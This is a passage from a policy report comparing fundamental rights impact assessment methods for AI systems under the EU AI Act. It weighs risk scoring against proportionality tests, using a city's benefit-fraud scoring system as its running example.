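Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė suggest that Parliament distinguish between measures that mainly remove duplication and those that change the protection of rights. They put more consistent templates in the first category. That seems right for a common form, but a binding methodology could have a greater effect. For example, requiring controllers to judge proportionality before assessing discrimination would influence which systems passed. Controllers would also lose some of their freedom to use the four-step order for a DPIA.

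Another proposed amendment could reduce the number of DPIAs by making the definition of personal data depend more on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the people in them. Critics fear that this would weaken protection for pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names. A company that could not identify anyone from such data might no longer need a DPIA to analyse them. Deployers would still have to carry out an FRIA where Article 27 of the AI Act requires one, because that duty does not depend on personal data.

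## How do other FRIA procedures divide the work?

The number of steps in a FRIA procedure is a poor guide to what it involves. Janssen and colleagues, the Dutch government, researchers in Milan and the Council of Europe all divide the work into four steps, but only the first two include a full proportionality test. A city that wants to score benefit files for possible fraud would do better to check whether a procedure requires it to justify the system, whom it has to involve, whether anyone can stop the project, and what happens after the launch.

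### The Dutch FRAIA

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is a questionnaire for Dutch public bodies. The English version, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), is 99 pages long. A team of officials discusses the questions before their organisation develops, buys, adjusts or uses an algorithm, and writes down the answers and the main reasons for them. The questionnaire has four parts:

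- Part 1, "Why?", covers the problem, the objectives, the public values at stake, the legal basis and the division of responsibilities.
- Part 2, "What?", covers the data that go into the algorithm (2A) and the algorithm itself (2B), including its accuracy and whether people can understand how it works.
- Part 3, "How?", covers the way the organisation will use the output, communicate about it and evaluate it.
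- Part 4 covers fundamental rights.

The first three parts correspond to the stages in which an organisation makes decisions about an algorithm: preparation, development and use. Part 4 covers fundamental rights, which matter in all three stages, and the team reuses many of its earlier answers there.

Part 1 resembles step 1 of the four-step model but is more demanding. The team has to explain why it needs an algorithm when a non-digital method might solve the problem. It also has to rank its objectives and state them precisely enough to measure the results later. Saving money is an acceptable objective. In one of the ministry's examples, an organisation wants to analyse texts automatically so that it can cut four full-time jobs. The team later has to weigh this objective against people's rights, which is much easier if it has openly recorded a saving of four salaries rather than "efficiency".

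### The seven questions about rights

In Part 4, the team works through seven questions for each right that the algorithm may affect:

1. Fundamental right. Which right does the algorithm affect? For every algorithm, the team must check at least equal treatment, data protection, and the rights to good administration and a fair procedure. An annex lists many others.
2. Specific legislation. Does a law already set conditions for limiting this right? If that law covers every kind of limitation, the team applies it and skips the remaining questions for that right. The ministry treats the GDPR as such a law for data protection.
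3. Seriousness. How serious is the interference? The team marks it red (serious), yellow (medium) or green (less serious).
4. Objectives. What is the algorithm for? The team copies its answer from Part 1.
5. Suitability. Will the algorithm achieve those objectives? This calls for a realistic forecast, including the errors the algorithm will make.
6. Necessity and subsidiarity. Could another tool, or a measure that softens the harm, achieve the objectives with less damage to the right?
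7. Balancing and proportionality. Are the objectives important enough to justify what remains of the interference?

The list closely follows the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. It omits basis in law only because Part 1 covers it, but it also has no separate question on respect for the essence of a right. Under question 3, the team considers how close the interference comes to the core of the right, but treats this as a matter of degree. In the ministry's example of freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, a full lockdown enforced with fines is a serious interference, and a duty to report events is a light one. A measure that leaves nothing of the right has no separate category, so a team could mark it red and then try to justify it with an important objective, which Article 52(1) would not allow.

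The colour determines how strict the later questions are. If the interference is red, the team needs much stronger evidence that the algorithm works, and only weighty objectives can justify the interference. The ministry concedes that no colour is objectively correct and mainly wants teams to discuss the choice openly and explain it. But a team that hopes to go ahead has a reason to prefer yellow.

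The ministry's own example, which it calls completely fictitious, is an algorithm that predicts social security fraud. Its answers can be summed up as follows:

| Right | Seriousness | Suitable? | Necessary? | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | See DPIA | See DPIA | See DPIA | See DPIA |
| No indirect discrimination by national origin | Red | Yes | Yes, but only with mitigating measures | No |
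| Effective remedy | Green | Yes | Yes, with extra care in explaining decisions | Yes |

The algorithm in the example fails the assessment because of discrimination alone. Even with the mitigating measures, it leads officials to check a protected group more quickly and stigmatises its members, and the benefits do not outweigh that. People's ability to challenge a decision is largely intact, but the team judges each right separately, so this cannot offset the discrimination. The city with the 10% and 3.75% false-positive rates would face the same problem if it could not close the gap.

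As the example also shows, a team using the FRAIA considers mitigation under question 6, before the final weighing, whereas the four-step model puts it after the justification. If the team adopts a measure, it has to go through the questions again for that measure to check whether it makes the interference less serious. The FRAIA therefore avoids the main objection to the order of the four-step model. Steps 2, 3 and 4 of that model all fit into Part 4 of the FRAIA.

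### How the FRAIA uses the DPIA

The ministry designed the FRAIA as an overarching tool, and officials can copy answers between it and a DPIA. The ministry warns that the algorithm and the data processing may have different objectives, and that a DPIA is too narrow to replace the FRAIA.

For data protection itself, though, the FRAIA relies almost entirely on the DPIA, as the first row of the example shows. This avoids duplicate work, but any weakness in the DPIA carries over. If the city's DPIA approved the use of ten years of tax records without considering whether two years would be enough, nobody would have to reconsider that in Part 4. The team still has to examine discrimination and legal remedies itself, which limits the damage. A city that did a poor DPIA and no FRAIA might overlook those as well.

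### Mantelero's three phases

Mantelero's method is closer to ordinary risk management. Its three phases are planning and risk identification, risk analysis, and risk management. He wrote it for organisations that develop or use AI and for the EU and national bodies that must produce official guidance.

In the first phase of Mantelero's procedure, the organisation describes the system and its context, identifies the rights that the system could affect, and records existing safeguards and the people it should consult. This phase covers step 1 of the four-step model and the first half of step 2. In the second phase, the organisation estimates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right. It does not combine the results, so a low risk to freedom of expression cannot hide a high risk to equal treatment. In the third phase, it chooses measures and then estimates the risks again to check whether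 they worked.

The procedure has no separate phase for proportionality. Legal balancing is one of several reasons why a risk may not count, for instance because the law requires the feature that causes it or because a competing interest prevails. Balancing therefore has a narrower role than in step 3 of the four-step model, where the organisation must justify every interference. This could lead an organisation to stop too soon. For example, a city that is legally allowed to combine tax and benefit records still has to protect those records and correct mismatched names.

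If the city used this method for its fraud system, it would find the higher error rate for the minority in the second phase, correct the name matching in the third, and estimate the risk again. That is a sensible way to improve a system the city has decided to use. But the city might never compare the system with a simple check of declared income against tax records, because the phases cover the risks of the chosen system rather than the alternatives to it.

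Mantelero's phases match three of the four required contents of a DPIA (the description, the risk assessment and the measures), but not the assessment of necessity and proportionality. His method therefore fits Article 27 of the AI Act well, since Article 27 doesn't require that assessment either. It also suits providers better than the FRAIA does, because a company still developing a product can change it after each round of analysis.

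### The ECNL and Danish Institute guide

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published their guide in December 2025, after the AI Act had become law. ECNL tailored it to public authorities that deploy high-risk systems, although any organisation can use it. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a short course for civil society organisations, outlines the guide's five phases:

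1. Planning and scoping. The deployer decides when to carry out the FRIA, who will do it, whom to consult, what resources it needs, and which system and use it will cover.
2. Assessing and mitigating impacts. It uses scenarios to identify risks to rights, judges how severe and likely they are, and chooses measures.
3. Deployment decision and public reporting. It decides whether to use the system, taking account of the remaining risks and of proportionality, and publishes a summary.
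4. Monitoring and review. It checks whether the measures work and updates the FRIA when circumstances change.
5. Consultation with affected groups. It involves the people affected or their representatives, experts and civil society.

The first four phases happen in sequence, while the fifth, consultation, runs through all of them. Rintamäki and Pandit also divide the FRIA into five steps, but the matching number is a coincidence, because they divided it to work out how software could support it.

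The guide puts proportionality after mitigation. Like the order of ICTRecht's template, this suits the final balance, but the city may spend months on scenarios and safeguards before considering whether it needs the system. ECNL treats a comparison with less intrusive options, including "no AI", as a sign of a strong FRIA, but its outline doesn't assign that comparison to a phase. The city would do best to make the comparison during planning, when the idea is still easy to drop.

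The AI Act requires public authorities to publish a summary of their FRIA in an EU database of high-risk systems. Banks and insurers do not have to, and entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public cannot see. A summary may also be too general to be of much use, so ECNL advises civil society organisations to request the full FRIA under freedom of information laws.

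ECNL divides the work between the FRIA and the DPIA much as the Dutch ministry does. It wants the FRIA to concentrate on the wider effects on rights instead of duplicating the privacy analysis. That is efficient, but some problems belong in both assessments. The city's mismatched foreign names, for example, are inaccurate data, which a DPIA should cover, but they also cause unequal treatment, which the FRIA should cover. If different teams write the two documents, each could leave the problem to the other.

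### Filters and scores

Two methods from Italy focus more on sorting and measuring risks. *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of filters, or "gates", so that organisations examine only the most relevant effects in detail. The team comes from the University of Milan and the consulting firm Deloitte.

In Phase 0, the organisation records the system's purpose, area of use and stage of development. These answers determine which questions appear in Phase 1, a human rights checklist. Only topics that score high on the checklist go on to Phase 2, where staff consider concrete scenarios. They judge the effects on individuals and on society, how hard the harm would be to reverse, and how long it would last. They classify each scenario as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, and propose a remedy with a named owner for each one that is relevant or partially relevant.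 A final output stage combines the results in tables and charts.

Filters save time, but a wrong answer can remove relevant questions. The method's case study shows this with an invented chatbot that collects information from patients before they see a doctor. The chatbot uses large language models, the technology behind most generative AI, but it is recorded in Phase 0 as having no generative AI functions, so the related questions are skipped. Such an error is hard to notice later because nobody sees the missing questions.

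Phase 1 also excludes data governance from the rest of the assessment, because the organisation already has policies for limiting personal data and checking outside sources. But a chatbot that records patients' symptoms interferes with their right to data protection however good those policies are. The policies make the interference less serious and easier to justify, but the organisation still has to justify it. The method has no stage for this, so a hospital would have to rely on its DPIA.

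In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose FRIAct, a framework for deployers that consists of a questionnaire and a matrix. The questionnaire has open questions about the system's purpose, its technical features and the people it affects, and produces a general risk indicator. In the matrix, the deployer rates the severity and probability of the harm to each Charter right. Combining the two gives a final score for each right.

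The researchers tried the framework on LoanLens, a system that scores people's creditworthiness. It combines a conventional machine learning model with a generative AI tool that supports the bank's decisions. The score for each right lets a bank quickly see whether a right such as privacy or non-discrimination needs more attention. Like a DPIA, the matrix uses severity and probability, but the framework links them to specific rights. The bank would still need to explain in words why an interference is justified, because a score does not include that reasoning.

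### HUDERIA

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of the same work as the Council's 2021 draft for such an assessment. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the final text, *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), on 28 November 2024. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) reprints it with lists of risk factors and examples.

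Both public and private organisations can use HUDERIA, at any point in a system's life. It has four elements:

1. Context-based risk analysis. The organisation describes the system, looks for circumstances that make harm more likely, identifies the rights at stake, and decides how much further assessment the system needs.
2. Stakeholder engagement. It gathers the views of people whom the system may affect.
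3. Risk and impact assessment. It examines in more detail how the harm could occur and how serious and likely it is.
4. Mitigation plan. It chooses measures and, where appropriate, arranges remedies for people who suffer harm.

HUDERIA's elements only partly overlap with the four-step model. It spreads risk assessment over the first and third elements and has a separate element for participation, but none for justification. The first element mentions "proportionality", but uses it to mean that the effort put into the assessment should match the risk, not to refer to the legal test.

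The closest thing to that test is a set of "zero questions", which help the organisation decide whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. The organisation considers whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the system would meet its needs, whether the effects would be fair to different groups, whether it has good enough data and enough resources to deal with the risks, and whether the system could be misused. The first two points resemble necessity and suitability. But the organisation may count social benefits beyond the system's main purpose, which makes the weighing looser than under the Charter. A city could cite better statistics on poverty as a benefit of its fraud system, even if it would not have been allowed to combine everyone's records just to produce them.

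In HUDERIA, the organisation asks the zero questions at the end of the first element, before it spends money on consultation and detailed analysis, and can revisit them once it has chosen its measures. This is close to the workable version of the four-step model, which has a provisional and a final weighing, except that in HUDERIA the second weighing is optional.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and organisations may change the order of its elements or use only some of them. The Council of Europe stresses that its lists of risk factors are neither best practice nor minimum standards. This flexibility makes sense for a method meant for many countries with different laws, but it also means that an organisation can say it used HUDERIA without making clear what it did. If the city already has a DPIA, it can cite that as supporting evidence, but the DPIA does not replace the HUDERIA analysis.

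### Who takes part

In the FRAIA, outsiders can influence an algorithm's purpose more easily than the judgement about rights. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations suggests involving a citizen panel or an interest group in Part 1. For Part 4, it lists only the project leader, a legal adviser and an expert in the field where the organisation will use the algorithm. Benefit claimants might therefore comment on the aim of fighting fraud but have no say in whether the interference with their rights is red or yellow. The ministry's lists are not exhaustive, so a city could still invite claimants to take part in Part 4.

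In the Milan method, the organisation assigns each checklist question to an internal expert. Involving outsiders is planned but not yet part of the method. The internal experts know how the organisation works and must provide evidence that its safeguards are effective, but they may be judging safeguards they run themselves.

ECNL makes the strongest case for consulting people throughout the assessment. It points out that migrant organisations can warn a public body about language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing, which can all lead a fraud system to flag the wrong people. In the city's case, such an organisation might have predicted the problem with foreign names before anyone measured an error rate. The AI Act encourages participation in a recital but does not require it.

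HUDERIA makes consultation optional but explains in some detail how to do it. The organisation first identifies the people affected, especially those who face the greatest risk and have the least influence over the system. The team then considers how its own background may limit what it notices. A team of well-paid officials, for example, might not realise how quickly a delayed benefit payment leads to unpaid rent. Finally, the team sets objectives and chooses a suitable method before the consultation starts.

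### Who can stop the system

All these procedures leave the organisation in charge of its own assessment, so it matters whether refusing to use the system is a normal outcome. It is in the guide from ECNL and the Danish Institute, whose third phase is a decision on whether to deploy. ECNL expects a strong FRIA to include the option of delaying or dropping a system whose risks the deployer cannot mitigate. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute adds that the team needs a mandate to advise against deployment. Without one, a junior official who concludes that the city should cancel its contract may rate the risk as medium instead of saying so.

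The FRAIA also allows for an algorithm to be rejected. A team completes it successfully only if the assessment in Part 4 is positive, and otherwise has to look for alternatives or further measures and start again. The ministry advises teams to consider dropping an algorithm if the interference is red or yellow and they still doubt that it is necessary. However, the three people listed for Part 4 do not include the commissioning client, who is primarily responsible for carrying out the FRAIA. They may therefore have to persuade a client who did not take part in their discussion.

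HUDERIA lets an organisation end a project after the first element if the system is incompatible with human rights. The 2021 draft ruled out any system with an unmitigated high risk, but the adopted text leaves more to the organisation's judgement.

In the Milan method, every relevant scenario leads to a remedy, and there is no stage for deciding against the system. A hospital could still reject the system, but the procedure steers staff towards repairing it. The four-step model has a similar weakness because it has no rule for what happens when a justification fails. CECU wants refusal to be an option whenever an organisation cannot justify a system as proportionate. This would be a small addition to most of these procedures, since an interference that fails the proportionality test is unlawful anyway.

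### What happens after the launch

Before the launch, the city can only estimate how many honest people its system will flag. Six months later, it can count them among the files it has investigated. A procedure that ends with mitigation, as the four-step model does, assigns no one to compare the two figures.

The guide from ECNL and the Danish Institute has a separate phase for monitoring and evaluation. In the FRAIA, evaluation belongs to Part 3 and uses the measurable objectives from Part 1. FRIAct's questionnaire and matrix are both meant for use before deployment and during monitoring. In the Milan method, the organisation decides in Phase 0 who will keep the description of the system up to date.

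HUDERIA sets out the most extensive plan for reassessment, which runs until the organisation retires the system. The plan covers changes in the world as well as in the software. For example, if the national register adopted a new way of spelling foreign names, the city's error rates could change suddenly without any update from the supplier. But the organisation chooses how often to check and what triggers a new assessment, so a city that set no trigger might not notice such a change.

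Monitoring is of limited use if the results cannot prompt a review of the decision. If a city expected a false-positive rate of 5% but finds 12%, it should return to the proportionality test, because it relied on the 5% figure to justify the system.

| Procedure | Stages | Main user | Proportionality | Participation | Decision on use | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step model | Purpose; risks; justification; mitigation | Organisations using AI | Step 3, before mitigation | No separate step | No rule if the justification fails | No separate step |
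| FRAIA | Why; what; how; fundamental rights | Dutch public bodies | Questions 4 to 7 of Part 4, with mitigation in question 6 | Possible in Part 1 | Part 4 must come out positive | Evaluation in Part 3 |
| Mantelero | Planning and risk identification; risk analysis; risk management | Providers and deployers | As a reason why a risk may not count | Planned in the first phase | No separate phase | Repeated assessment |
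| ECNL and Danish Institute | Planning; assessment and mitigation; decision and reporting; monitoring; consultation | Deployers, mainly public authorities | Phase 3, after mitigation | Throughout | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
| Milan method | System overview; checklist; impact assessment; output | Organisations covered by the AI Act | No stage | Internal experts; outsiders planned | No separate stage | Named people update the overview |
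| FRIAct | Questionnaire; matrix | Deployers | Not one of the two components | Questionnaire covers the people affected | Scores inform the deployer | Both components reused |
| HUDERIA | Context-based risk analysis; stakeholder engagement; risk and impact assessment; mitigation plan | Public and private organisations | Partly, through the zero questions | Optional second element | Possible after the first element | Review until the system retires |

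## Should harm to a right be scored as a risk or justified as an interference?

An organisation needs to do both. It can use a score to identify where a system is likely to do the most harm, and therefore where to spend time and money on safeguards, but it also needs a justification to establish whether it may cause that harm at all. The dispute matters most for procedures that contain only a score, since staff may well take low ratings as permission.

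Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, trace the problem to the GDPR, which refers to "risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". Risks and rights are hard to reconcile because risk managers think in degrees of likelihood and severity, whereas lawyers traditionally treat a right as either respected or violated. Later laws added more terms. The AI Act refers to both "risk of harm" and "impact on fundamental rights", and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, refers to "negative effects" on the exercise of rights.

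A "risk to a right" could simply mean the chance that someone suffers damage, such as lost income. According to Malgieri and Santos, Raphaël Gellert takes it to mean the risk of breaching the GDPR's principles. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave connect it with legal uncertainty, because people may not yet know whether a court would find that a new technology violates a right. Under the first reading, the city that scores benefit files for fraud would have to estimate how many people miss a rent payment. Under the second, it would have to check whether its data are accurate enough for the GDPR, and under the third, whether a court would call its unequal error rates discrimination.

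### The case for scoring

The AI Act and the GDPR both treat risk as a matter of probability and severity, so an organisation has to estimate both to comply with these laws. It has to do this before anyone has used the system, when it can only forecast violations.

Scoring also helps an organisation set priorities. Suppose the city finds five problems with its fraud system and can fix two before the launch. Ratings rank the problems, which the proportionality test does not do, though it might show that the system is unacceptable as it stands. The city can also repeat the ratings a year later to see whether its measures worked.

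A system's interference with a right can be justified and still cause harm worth reducing. Even after the city has shown that it is legally justified in investigating people, a high risk rating for delayed payments would give it a reason to speed up the investigations.

Malgieri and Santos, who prefer a rights-based approach, concede that assessing the risk of damage is more predictable. An assessor can start from kinds of damage that laws and courts already recognise, then estimate how likely each is. In principle the assessor could also ignore mere nuisances, although the Court of Justice has rejected a minimum threshold for non-material damage under the GDPR. A person's fear that someone will misuse their data can count as non-material damage.

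### The case for justification

Some interferences are certain, so estimating their likelihood is pointless. The city will combine the records of all 100,000 recipients on the first day. It can rate this as certain and not very severe, but the rating doesn't show whether the city has a good enough reason to do it.

A right can be violated without provable harm. An official who secretly reads someone's private messages without authority violates that person's right to private life, even if the person never loses money or feels distress as a result. Mireille Hildebrandt, whose argument Malgieri and Santos adopt in part, holds that what matters is the breach of the norm, whether or not anyone can identify damage.

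An assessor who looks for damage will also mostly find the kinds that are easy to measure, such as lost income, which can be counted in euros, and injuries, which doctors can grade. It is much harder to measure the harm done when people stop searching for information about an illness because they think someone is watching. Malgieri and Santos therefore expect risk methods to neglect privacy, freedom of expression and group rights.

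The strongest argument against scoring, though, is that it ignores a system's purpose. Two systems that use the same data and make the same errors would get the same ratings, even if one is used to detect benefit fraud and the other to target loan advertisements. The Court of Justice does consider purpose. In Google Spain, its 2014 judgment on search results, it held that the operator's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference. In Tele2 Sverige, it held that only the fight against serious crime could justify laws requiring companies to retain traffic and location data.

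The rights-based approach also needs some scale of severity. A violation may be a yes-or-no matter, but deciding whether a right has been violated involves questions of degree. In La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 judgment on data retention, the Court held that assessing a justification involves "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the aim is important enough. The disagreement is therefore about what the organisation does with its ratings and whether the ratings alone are enough to decide anything.

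### Rating one right

Mantelero rates the impact on each right using four factors. Probability (how likely the harm is) and exposure (how many people it could reach) determine the likelihood. Gravity (how bad the harm is) and effort (how hard it is to overcome the harm and reverse its effects) determine the severity. Likelihood and severity then determine the overall impact on that right. Each matrix uses labels from low to very high instead of numbers. The combined DPIA and FRIA template from DPD en xarxa follows the same sequence in seven tables, one for each factor and one for each combination.

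One example is the fraud system's effect on equal treatment. The city expects to wrongly flag 1,960 recipients from the ethnic minority, and in this version of the plan it stops payments during an investigation. The combined ratings below are assumptions because they depend on how the matrices are drawn up.

1. Probability. The city's tests leave little doubt that wrong flags will fall more heavily on the minority. It rates this very high.
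2. Exposure. The 1,960 people are about a tenth of the minority's 20,000 recipients. The city rates this medium.
3. Likelihood. The matrix turns very high and medium into high.
4. Gravity. Some people will be unable to pay their rent, so the city chooses high.
5. Effort. Back payments would replace the money but not a lost home. The city chooses high again.
6. Severity. Two high ratings give high.
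7. Overall impact. High likelihood and high severity give high.

The city then decides to keep paying benefits during investigations and to correct the mismatched names. It rates the factors again. Gravity and effort fall to low because nobody loses income, and probability falls to medium because the city expects the correction to close most of the gap between the groups. If the matrices now give a low overall impact, the residual risk is low.

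Exposure is the weak point in this calculation. The same 1,960 people are only 2% of all recipients, so a city that used all recipients as its reference group could choose low instead of medium. A city could also argue for very high, because all 20,000 minority recipients face the greater chance of an error. The labels don't specify which group to count, so the city should write down its choice and the reason for it.

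Another easy mistake is to count one fact twice. The city could use a 10% error rate to rate probability, as the chance that a given person is wrongly flagged, or to rate exposure, as the share of the group affected. Using it for both would make the likelihood look lower than it is.

### The 2026 note and the Catalan tool

The European Commission's research directorate has since issued advice based on the same method. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, explains it to researchers applying for EU funding and to the ethics experts reviewing their projects. Researchers rate each right separately on four levels, without converting the ratings into numbers or averaging them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. An annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter,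 which should make it harder to assess only privacy.

The note is not official guidance and creates no new obligations. It could still influence projects, because reviewers who follow its checklist would ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. Rijo points out that Mantelero cites only the original AI Act and accessed the note's online sources between January and May 2024. This matters for dates but hardly affects the ratings, because the 2026 amendments did not change the duty to identify risks of harm.

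On 7 October 2026, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) released free desktop software that applies the method. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, enters four ratings for each right and adds mitigation measures. The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. The underlying model comes from a working group that Mantelero led, so Rijo's note and the software are not independent evidence that the method works.

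Software can stop a user from forgetting a factor or combining two ratings wrongly, but it cannot check whether "medium" was the right choice. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, and it leaves the organisation responsible for analysing them. The program runs entirely on the user's computer, so the authority doesn't see the ratings as people enter them. This protects confidential information, but the authority cannot use the tool to notice if, for example, every municipality rates discrimination as low.

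The stages Rijo lists do not include a proportionality test, because the method leaves balancing until after the ratings. An organisation that treats the exported report as the complete assessment could easily omit that test.

### What an average would hide

Suppose that the city replaced the four labels with the numbers 1 to 4 and averaged them, and that discrimination in the original plan was rated very high.

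| Right | Rating | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Very high | 4 |
| Data protection | Low | 1 |
| Private life | Low | 1 |
| Good administration | Low | 1 |
| Average | "Medium" after rounding | 1.75 |

The average makes a grave problem look moderate. If the city adds four rights that the system barely affects, such as freedom of religion, and scores each of them 1, the average falls to about 1.4, which rounds to "low". Checking more rights would improve the city's result without any change to the system.

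Mantelero rates the impact on each right separately, so strong protection of one right cannot offset harm to another. He illustrates this with credit scoring. Good security for the city's files does not help a recipient who loses her benefit because of a misspelt name. The safeguard may also benefit different people from those who are harmed.

Even when the rights are kept separate, low exposure can pull down the rating of a grave harm to a single right. Malgieri and Santos cite an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights in which a product has three harmful effects, each on five people out of 100, and the five are always women who defend human rights. A matrix that considers only the number of people affected would make the problem look small and hide this pattern. The city would do better to rate the minority separately from other recipients and to show the gravity rating next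 to the overall result.

### What makes an interference severe

Malgieri and Santos find the criteria for choosing between labels vague. They object that terms such as "gravity", "intensity", "seriousness" and "magnitude" are mostly synonyms of severity. Defining a severe interference as one of great magnitude therefore doesn't help an assessor choose a label.

They also criticise several existing procedures. They accept that Mantelero has to rely on expert judgement and consider his elements of gravity (intensity, consequences and duration) important, but think he doesn't explain well enough how to apply them. They consider the Dutch FRAIA's term "seriousness" vague, although they also use the FRAIA to support their own view that severity depends on the core meaning of each right. Of Yeung and Bygrave's criteria (culpability, scale and magnitude), they reject culpability because it is a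 factor in choosing a penalty. The city's system harms a recipient just as much if nobody intended to discriminate.

Malgieri and Santos propose treating interference as a spectrum. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, and filming them there is more serious. Filming them through their living-room window is worse, and filming them on the toilet is among the gravest interferences with privacy. A court would find a violation at some point on this spectrum, but an assessor can rank the cases without knowing exactly where that point is.

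To place a case on the spectrum, an assessor would use three groups of criteria and rate each criterion as low, medium or high:

| Group | Criteria | What the city might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of legal rules | Severity indicated by the law; reversibility; duration and frequency; scope; number of different rules breached | Whether unequal error rates breach equal-treatment law, and for how long |
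| Perception | Views of society, affected groups and individuals | How minority organisations see the extra investigations |
| Effects on people's lives | Money; time; number of people affected; reversibility; well-being | Missed rent, hours spent on appeals, anxiety |

The source cited for duration is Janssen and colleagues' 2022 article, which links the list to the four-step model. The list is much more concrete than "gravity". For example, an official who does not know how to rate mental distress can still find out how many weeks people wait for their money.

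It also has problems, many of which Malgieri and Santos acknowledge. They suggest using the size of the possible fine as one indication of severity, but legislators also set fines to deter. The GDPR's lower maximum fine applies to failing to carry out a DPIA, even when the project could ruin people's lives. Counting breached rules can also mislead, because several articles may repeat one duty. For example, a company that fails to tell people they can withdraw their consent could breach at least four GDPR provisions that all serve the same purpose.

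Perception is hard to assess before the launch because nobody has experienced the system yet, so the city would have to consult people in a similar position. It shouldn't simply adopt their views, because the Danish Institute warns that people may suspect an interference that hasn't happened or be unaware of one that has. For instance, a user may feel safe because a platform promises to anonymise data, even though others can still identify her.

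The more basic difficulty is that Malgieri and Santos start from breaches of legal rules. They do this because laws give fundamental rights more definite content. But an interference can be lawful and still serious, as with compulsory fingerprints on identity cards. If the city expects to comply with every rule, much of the first group of criteria will seem irrelevant, even though the city still needs to know how serious the interference is in order to justify it. The criteria on people's lives are more useful for this because they apply whether or not anyone has broken the law.

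### Balancing within the analysis of legal risk

In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) try to bring balancing into the risk assessment itself. They divide legal risk into the risk that a system breaches legal obligations and the detriment it may cause to fundamental rights. This distinction helps with lawful but serious interferences, because an organisation that examines only its obligations protects rights indirectly, through existing rules, and may overlook harm that no specific rule covers.

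Ferrigno and colleagues propose that an organisation work through "what-if" scenarios, from general to specific. For example, "AI in law enforcement" is too broad to assess, so the assessor narrows it to facial recognition or predictive policing and identifies the obligations and rights involved in each. If a use promotes one right and damages another, the assessor applies proportionality to decide which right has priority.

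The justification relies on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until new information defeats it. The city might conclude that it may score files because fraud drains public money and random checks find too little of it. That conclusion no longer holds if the city discovers that the system wrongly flags the minority far more often. It may hold again once the city has corrected the names and tested the result. This approach suits an assessment that the organisation has to update. Unlike a rating that moves from medium to high, it also records why the answer changed.

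The approach is still a conceptual framework. Ferrigno and colleagues leave the formal model and the algorithms to future work, and they admit that companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared to apply fundamental rights directly. Their account of Article 27 includes a six-week period for input from outside bodies, which the article as enacted does not require.

### Who may judge proportionality

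If proportionality needs reasoned judgement, it matters who makes that judgement. Moniz (2026), in *DPIAs' role in fundamental rights governance*, argues that the GDPR makes controllers "quasi-judicial actors" because they have to resolve conflicts between fundamental rights when they assess necessity and proportionality. Moniz sees this as a shift from public oversight to private governance. The difficulties are subjectivity, doubtful legitimacy and inconsistent results. For example, two companies with the same system could reach opposite conclusions.

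The comparison with a judge makes the controller seem more impartial than it is. A judge has no stake in the outcome and hears both sides, while a controller assesses its own project and may never speak to the people affected. Supervisors should therefore probably read its written justification more as a party's argument than as a judgment.

Scholars had already disputed whether controllers should balance rights at all. Malgieri and Santos record that Gellert favoured it in a 2016 article, that Bart van der Sloot opposed it in 2017, and that the two then exchanged replies. Malgieri and Santos themselves point out that the GDPR obliges private organisations to assess necessity and proportionality. That is a good answer to a controller that doesn't want to do the balancing, but it doesn't show that leaving the balancing to controllers is legitimate.

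A better reply is that the controller's decision is provisional. Malgieri and Santos distinguish the assessment before use from a court's later review, in which judges may consider whether the organisation did its assessment properly. Someone has to decide before the system starts, and courts cannot examine every project in advance. But this reply is weaker in practice, because a DPIA normally stays with the controller. People rarely see the reasoning they might want to challenge, so the controller's decision is usually final in effect.

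Replacing the justification with a score would not solve Moniz's problem. Someone at the company would still have to rate losing a benefit for a month as "medium", and that rating also requires a judgement about how much the right matters. The judgement would be harder to see, because the company could give the rating without explaining it.

The objection is also less serious for public bodies, because residents can hold a city to account through elections and the courts. A bank that decides its own interest outweighs its borrowers' rights has no comparable mandate.

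Moniz recommends standard guidelines, more transparency, stronger involvement of the people concerned and more resources for data protection authorities. Guidelines could make the results more consistent, and publication would let others test the arguments, but the controller would still make the decision. Only the authorities could provide independent review, so giving them more resources may be the most important recommendation, at least for projects as intrusive as SyRI.

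### How far separate steps settle the dispute

Separate steps for risk and proportionality prevent the most serious mistake, which is to treat a low score as a justification. They also allow for combinations that a single result would conceal:

| | The interference is justified | The interference is not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Low residual risk | Use the system and monitor it | Do not use it, however small the harm |
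| High residual risk | Look for further measures, and consult the data protection authority if a DPIA shows the risk | Do not use it |

A separate step for necessity and proportionality only helps if it covers the relevant interferences. The template from DPD en xarxa places that step in its DPIA half, while the FRIA half consists of a questionnaire and the risk matrices. An early form, used for both assessments, has a yes-or-no box on whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, would give the same results. The city could therefore justify its use of tax records in detail but only score the discrimination.

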